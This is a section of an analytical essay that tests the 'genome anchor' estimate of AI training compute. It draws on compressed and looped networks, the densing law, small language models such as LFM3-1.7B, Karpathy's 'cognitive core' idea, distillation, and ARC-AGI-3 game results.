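More passes per round helped at first, then stopped helping:

| Passes per round | Sudoku accuracy |
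|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% |
| 10 | 81.9% |
| 21 | 87.4% |
| 36 | 84.2% |
| 42 | 85.8% |

Going from 3 to 10 passes added about 2.7 percentage points per extra pass, and going from 10 to 21 added only 0.5. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that harder problems might benefit from more passes but didn't test this.

Making the network bigger worked less well than running it more often. Using four layers instead of two, at about the same total depth, lowered accuracy from 87.4 to 79.5 percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit because there were only 1,000 training puzzles, but has no theory to support this. If so, this gives the architecture reading some support, since years-long training examples would also be scarce. But the researchers could shuffle each Sudoku into 1,000 new ones, which nobody can do with five years of experience.

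### Looping adds reasoning but not stored knowledge

Some language models also run the same layers several times before predicting each token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that this looping made models better at using facts they had learned, including in questions that require combining several facts. It didn't increase the number of facts they could store, which depended on the number of parameters.

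The paper suggests that a model stores its facts as a network of links, and that each loop helps it follow them. To say where a film's director was born, for example, the model has to follow one link from the film to the director and another from the director to the birthplace. An ordinary model may need to learn how to follow a link separately in several layers, whereas a looped model can learn it once. This might also let it learn such tasks from fewer examples. The paper supports the idea of searching linked facts with a mathematical proof, but only for a simplified model, not for the models trained for the paper.

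So looping can't fix the storage problem for the architecture reading. A network with 750 million parameters would still have to keep some of what it learned outside its trained weights, however many times it ran.

A generated network has more room than a looped one to store what it learns. In Zador's digit experiment, 1,973 parameters determined the 636,010 starting weights, but later training could change every weight. A genome-sized code could similarly set up a network with trillions of weights that training could then change. So the architecture reading is more plausible for generated networks than for looped ones, though a model could use both methods.

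### Comparison with ten million FLOP per parameter

The genome anchor needs about 1.3e7 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. The table gives estimates of the same ratio for the systems above, counting two FLOP each time a network uses a weight and dividing by the number of learned parameters. The estimates assume a person could handle ten pictures, ten binary digits or four words per second, and would need ten minutes for a hard Sudoku and five for an ARC puzzle. The picture and digit rates are at the top of Cotra's range, and the puzzle times are guesses.

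| System | Learned parameters | FLOP per parameter per item | FLOP per parameter per subjective second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with four loops | Any number | 8 per token | 30 |
| Tiny Recursive Model, Sudoku | 5 million | 5e4 per puzzle | 90 |
| Modular reservoir, n = 40 | 16,000 | 60 per digit | 600 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 1.4 million | 400 per picture | 4,000 |
| Genomic bottleneck, MNIST, 322-fold | 1,973 | 640 per picture | 6,000 |
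| Wiring rules, new characters, 1,000-fold | 1,200 | 2,000 per picture | 2e4 |
| Wiring rules, MNIST, 4,000-fold | 160 | 8,000 per picture | 8e4 |
| Genomic bottleneck, CIFAR-10, 92-fold | 14,958 | 4e4 per picture | 4e5 |
| Tiny Recursive Model, ARC-AGI | 7 million | 6e8 per puzzle | 2e6 |
| Genome anchor | 750 million | – | 1.3e7 |

The two highest ratios are within a factor of about 35 of what the anchor needs, but both are less impressive than they seem. The CIFAR-10 network applies the same weights at many positions in a picture, so its ratio was already high before compression. On ARC puzzles, the Tiny Recursive Model solves 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and picks the most common answer, which multiplies the computation a thousandfold. Counting the model's puzzle-specific numbers as parameters would also lower its ratio about 70-fold.

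Reaching a high ratio is easy if the computation doesn't have to be useful. If the digit g-networks regenerated all the p-network's weights for every picture, the ratio would rise to about 6e5 FLOP per parameter per picture without changing the answers.

Generating 3e14 weights from 750 million parameters would take 400,000-fold compression, about a hundred times more than in the most compressed examples. The gap in size is even larger, since the largest generated network described above has 3.3 million weights. Zador's group notes that the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, because each extra binary digit in a neuron's label doubles the number of neurons the labels can distinguish. Labels of 37 digits would therefore be enough for a human brain. This means that a small g-network could assign a weight to every pair of neurons, but it doesn't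 mean that the weights would be any good.

### How well the objections hold up

The experiments weaken the objection that designers would need to know much more about brains. Random patterns compressed one digit-recognition network as well as wiring rules based on biological development did. The Tiny Recursive Model improved on its predecessor partly by dropping biologically justified features. But the designers relied on knowledge of the tasks. They gave g-networks the positions of pixels, placed units on grids and chose tasks that suited repeated modules. They also mostly started from network designs that already worked, and nobody has such a design for a transformative model.

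Cotra's point that researchers would already be using these methods if they saved computation remains strong. Ordinary training took about 20 passes through the digit images, while finding the compact code took about 83 (500 rounds, each using a sixth of the images). Barabási and colleagues report that training wiring rules took 97 seconds on average, compared with 89 seconds for an ordinary network. A compact code doesn't reduce the computation per example, because the large network still has to run, so it can save computation only if training needs fewer examples. However, these experiments weren't designed to minimise training computation. The Tiny Recursive Model did need little computation, learning Sudoku in less than 36 hours on one graphics processor, but Sudoku is a narrow task with very little to memorise.

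Gradient descent worked in all of these experiments, though not always at first, which partly answers the objection about search. Random g-networks produced nine-layer p-networks that wouldn't train, because their units output zeros and gave no gradient. Zador's group solved this by relying mostly on the ordinarily trained weights in the early rounds and gradually switching to the generated ones. Hamidi and colleagues found that some g-networks took much longer than others to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

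Longer calculations make a network harder to train. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 87.4 percent on Sudoku when the gradient covered seven consecutive passes, but 56.5 percent with a shortcut that covered only the final steps. Covering more passes uses more memory, and the runs that covered 13 ran out of it. The model can still learn to use 336 passes because training supplies the correct answer after every round of 21. A model training on a five-year episode might get no feedback on its performance until the end.

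## What billion-parameter language models show

The compact networks in those experiments recognised digits or solved puzzles. Ordinary language models of about the genome anchor's size perform a far wider range of tasks, so they give a better idea of how capable a billion-parameter model can be.

### From GPT-2 to the small models of 2026

GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, twice the genome anchor's central figure. In 2020, Cotra wrote that TabNine, which suggested code as programmers typed, ran on a version of GPT-2 trained further on about two million files from GitHub. She thought such tools were already a little useful for routine coding.

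Goedecke's *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* illustrates the progress since then with scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. GPT-3, which probably has 175 billion parameters, scored about 44 percent. Gemma 3B, a later Google model 58 times smaller, scored about 65 percent.

Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, released in October 2026, is only slightly larger than GPT-2, but it can call other programs, operate a web browser and run on a phone. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports that it outperforms the company's previous 2.6-billion-parameter model. ASCII.jp's *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化、ツール操作で大型モデル超えも Liquid AI「LFM3」発表* lists Liquid AI's own scores for the model and for Qwen3.5-9B, an Alibaba model with about five times as many parameters.

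| Test | What it measures | LFM3-1.7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL V4 | Calling other programs correctly | 71.4 | 62.8 |
| WebArena-Verified | Operating a web browser | 38.4 | 28.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| RULER 128K | Finding information in long texts | 65.6 | 87.1 |

The smaller model does better at tasks that follow a set procedure and pass work to other programs. It is 17 points behind on GPQA, which requires scientific knowledge and reasoning, but still scores far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

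Outside tests have found large differences between models of similar size. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports results on 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. Llama-3.2-3B solved none of them, Gemma 3 4B solved 13 percent and Qwen3-4B solved 60 percent. Velvet-14B, with over three times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, also solved none. In this range, how developers train a model seems to matter more than its exact size.

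Newer models don't always score higher. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on short structured tasks, where the best answers took about two tokens. Qwen Coder 3B scored 76 percent, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 67 and OLMo2 1B scored 34. Qwen3.5 2B scored 65, even though it is newer and larger than Qwen2.5 1.5B. However, the paper warns against reading much into the order of closely ranked models.

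Some useful models are smaller than the genome anchor's central figure. MNN-Pocket-0.3B, an Alibaba model with 300 million parameters, averages 50 points on 11 tests of knowledge, programming, maths and following instructions, according to kv.by's *Alibaba представила компактную ИИ-модель MNN-Pocket-0.3B*. Qwen3-0.6B, with twice as many parameters, averages 44. The compressed version of MNN-Pocket takes up 173 million bytes, less than a quarter of the genome's capacity. Its developers advise against using it for difficult maths or large programming projects. IT之家's *Ternary Bonsai 2 系列 AI 模型登场* describes a model with 2 billion parameters that also takes up less space than the genome, about 430 million bytes, because each parameter is −1, 0 or 1.

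### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly the size needed for a given score is falling. They define a model's density as

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model has

A model with 2 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. Finding the size of the equivalent reference model takes three steps:

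1. The researchers trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They then fitted a curve for the loss on correct answers: loss = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
2. Using better-trained models, they fitted a second curve that converts the loss into a test score.
3. For any other model, they worked back from its score to the loss, and from the loss to the number of parameters the reference design would need if it trained on a trillion tokens.

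They measured the density of 29 open models using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming, and found that the highest density doubled about every 95 days. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 covers 51 models released up to April of that year and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

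At that rate, a model with 750 million parameters would match the scores of a current 70-billion-parameter model in just under two years. The number of parameters needed to match a network with 3e14 parameters would fall to the anchor's size in about five and a half years.

The second extrapolation isn't credible because it assumes more than 18 consecutive halvings, and a small network eventually lacks the capacity for what it has to learn. The growth rate isn't constant either. On MMLU, Xiao and colleagues found that density grew 50 percent faster after the release of ChatGPT than before. They also warn that some developers' training data resemble the tests, which would make their models look denser than they are.

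More training data explains much of the increase in density. Meta trained Llama-1, a 2023 model with a density below 0.1, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. The method compares every model with a reference trained on one trillion tokens, so extra training data counts towards a model's density.

In the loss formula, reducing N makes the first term larger, so a smaller ordinary network needs more data to reach the same loss. If N is small enough, the first term alone exceeds the target, and no amount of data can bring the loss down to it. Under the architecture reading, a smaller network should instead need less data.

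LFM3-1.7B trained on 22 trillion tokens, or about 13,000 per parameter, compared with 28 data points per parameter in Cotra's formula. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 2.2e23 FLOP. The same calculation gives about 3e23 for GPT-3, which has a hundred times as many parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. A person reading at the speed used earlier would need about 220,000 years to read LFM3-1.7B's training text. Developers train small models on this much data partly because the models are cheap to run, so the amount they use doesn't show how little a better design might need.

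### Facts and skills

An average score can hide a small model's weaknesses. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems*, for example, ranks models that fit on a phone by averaging tests of tool use, instruction following, factual recall, science and maths. For the genome anchor, measuring a model's factual recall separately from its other abilities is more useful.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. Better training can compress the procedures, but a fact such as the year a particular university opened has to be stored, because it can't be worked out from general knowledge. Even if a model can narrow the date down to a 500-year period, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits, or four to five parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

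Li wrote a test of 1,400 factual questions, ranging from national capitals to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added roughly 15 percentage points to accuracy. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Among 100 models with known release dates, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

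In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran the first version of this study and found serious faults. The code raised negative scores to zero, which inflated small models' scores, and 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, though they consider neither estimate reliable. The result about time held up in all their checks. Li's revised version no longer penalises wrong answers, so scores can't go below zero.

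Over the same period, models of a given size improved a great deal on MMLU and on HumanEval, a programming test. Benjamin and Lawrence call the densing law paper "very suspect" but don't explain why in that post. They still don't think Li's result refutes it, because the law was never meant to cover rare facts.

The genome doesn't contain facts such as the year a university was founded. People learn these during their lives, so the fairest comparison is between the genome and a model's skills. The rapid improvement in skills at a fixed size is therefore some evidence for the architecture reading, and the lack of improvement in factual recall is only weak evidence against it. But these models learned their skills and facts from the same text, and it is unclear whether a model could have the skills without most of the facts.

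### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, thinks developers should try to separate a model's capability from its encyclopedic knowledge. He calls the part worth keeping the "cognitive core". One of his earlier posts, quoted in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, describes a model with a few billion parameters that trades away as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for capability. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he suggested that a billion parameters could be enough. He imagined having a productive conversation 20 years from now with a model of that size, which would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up.

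Karpathy argues that current models are large mainly because their training data are bad. A random document from the internet is mostly junk, and a model uses most of its parameters to memorise such material. Better models could filter the data for the parts useful for learning to think, and a much smaller model could then learn from those. He also thinks a good memory can make it harder to learn general patterns. A language model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice, whereas people are bad at memorising such strings and so have to look for general patterns.

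Patel objected that a billion was too many. He considers gpt-oss-20b, an open model, far better than the original GPT-4, which he puts at over a trillion parameters. If models could shrink that much in a few years, he thought the core could eventually need only millions. Karpathy replied that a model should need at least a billion parameters to do something interesting, and that it needs some basic knowledge because it can't think properly if it has to look everything up.

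Karpathy's figure of one billion is close to the genome anchor's 750 million, but he gave no calculation for it and didn't derive it from the genome, so the agreement is weak evidence for either number. His timescale is also much longer than the two to five years researchers should need to find a suitable design under the architecture reading.

Critics doubt that anyone can remove a model's knowledge and keep its intelligence. Goedecke points out that people learn to reason from concrete examples, and a model that loses the examples may also lose the technique. Good reasoning may also depend on abstractions that a small network has no room for. In research by the AI company Anthropic, questions about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a larger one also had patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" and "pet".

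The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He writes that if he had the same raw intelligence but far less knowledge, he would in practice be rather stupid, as young people often are.

LFM3's scores are consistent with both views. Its lead in tool use suggests that some skills need little stored knowledge. Its deficit on GPQA could come from missing facts or weaker reasoning, and retesting both models with a search engine would help distinguish the two explanations.

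A cognitive core would also need to store what it learns on the job. Karpathy compares a model's weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and its context, the text it is currently processing, to working memory. Patel estimates that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores about 320,000 bytes for each token of context. At that rate, a five-year episode of 500 million tokens would take up 160 trillion bytes, more than twice Zheng and Meister's upper estimate for the brain's synapses. Storage outside the trained weights can therefore be very large, although current models can't use a context anywhere near that long.

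### Computation, horizons and distillation

Small language models use far less computation than the genome anchor assumes. LFM3-1.7B uses about 3.4e9 FLOP per token, or 1.4e10 per subjective second at four tokens a second. The anchor's figure of 1e16 is about 700,000 times higher.

Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, which narrows the gap. If LFM3 wrote 10,000 tokens about a question that takes a person one minute, it would use about 6e11 FLOP per subjective second, still about 18,000 times less than the 1e16 needed. To reach that level, it would have to write about 3 million tokens for each second of human thought. Running its layers in a loop would multiply the computation only by the number of loops.

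The failures of small models are therefore weak evidence against the architecture reading, because a network of the same size might do better with much more computation. A success would be more informative, because if a model like LFM3 could do any remote job, a billion parameters would be enough and the anchor's estimate of brain-like computation would be far too high.

These models also learn mainly by predicting the next token rather than from episodes lasting years, so a good score on exam questions can't show whether a billion parameters would be enough for skills that take years to learn.

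Another difference is that many small models learn from larger ones, a method called distillation. Karpathy thinks that almost every small model comes from it. In ordinary training, a model sees only the token that came next. If a text reads "one plus one is two", the training penalises the answer "2" as much as "sausage", as Goedecke explains with a similar example. In distillation, a large "teacher" model supplies a probability for every possible next token, and the small "student" learns to match them by minimising

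loss = −Σ p_teacher(t) × log p_student(t)

The sum runs over all possible tokens t. If the teacher assigns a probability of 60 percent to "two", 39 percent to "2" and almost zero to "sausage", the student learns from one example that the first two answers are nearly interchangeable.

Distillation doesn't always produce unusually dense models. Xiao and colleagues compared five models made by distilling or pruning larger ones (pruning removes the less important parts of a network). Only one, Gemma-2-9B, was denser than its original. The researchers suspect that developers didn't train the others for long enough.

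But distillation does change what a small model can show about training compute. The genome anchor estimates the compute needed to find a good set of 750 million parameters from scratch. A developer who distils a model first trains a much larger teacher and then compresses the result, much as Zador's group trained a full network before fitting a smaller one to its weights. The compute used to find the small model should therefore include the compute used to train its teacher. A good distilled model proves that a compact solution exists, but it doesn't show how much compute is needed to find one from scratch, which the architecture reading also needs.

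### Cotra's video-game test

Cotra's hypothetical model that learns new video games as quickly as a person is a more direct test of learning ability. Mice can learn complicated behaviour, and she was less sure about smaller animals, so she assumed a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size. She gave it 3 billion parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, with each data point lasting one subjective hour.

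Her scaling formula then gives about 2e25 FLOP, which would cost about $200 million. She wasn't surprised that nobody had spent so much on something with little commercial value. GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a few examples but, as far as she knew, only tasks that a person could do in under a minute without learning anything new.

With one data point for each byte of a mouse's genome, the requirement falls to 1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8 = 2.7e23 FLOP, or $2.7 million, though she gives the figure as $2.25 million. Researchers could easily have afforded this in 2020, and she took the absence of such a model as substantial evidence against both readings of the genome anchor.

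The comparison is less fair than it looks, because Cotra changed two assumptions at once. She reduced the number of parameters and replaced her scaling formula with one data point per parameter. The table separates the two changes.

| Parameters | Data points | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e9 | 6.5e10, from the scaling formula | 2.3e25 | $230 million |
| 7.5e8 | 2.1e10, from the scaling formula | 7.7e24 | $77 million |
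| 7.5e8 | 7.5e8, one per parameter | 2.7e23 | $2.7 million |

Using the genome's size cuts the training cost by only a factor of three. The remaining factor of 28 comes from dropping the scaling formula, which Cotra kept when she calculated the genome anchor. With the formula, the test would have cost $77 million. In 2020, it would have been no more surprising that nobody had spent that much than that nobody had spent $200 million. The absence of such a model was therefore much weaker evidence against the genome anchor than Cotra thought.

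By 2026, AI systems had begun to learn unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games that are new to the player, who has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the games, while the best AI system scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 62.7 percent in September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing long contexts, it scored 99.9 percent.

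These games may be simpler than the ones Cotra had in mind, and the scores don't show how much practice on similar games went into training. More computation alone is also unlikely to explain such fast improvement. Grok 4's training run had already used over 20 times Cotra's 2.3e25 FLOP in 2025, yet no model scored even 1 percent in March 2026.

The result fits the neural network hypotheses with short or medium horizons better than the architecture reading. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, but both estimates for GPT-5.5 are above a trillion parameters, and there is no reason to think its successor has anything like 750 million. Large networks that learned mostly from short examples now seem able to learn new games. The data reading would also predict this, so Cotra's main evidence against it is now much weaker. But games that last minutes or hours can't show how many years-long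 examples a model would need. A high score from a model with about a billion parameters would be much better evidence for the architecture reading, provided its developers hadn't distilled it from a larger model that could already play.
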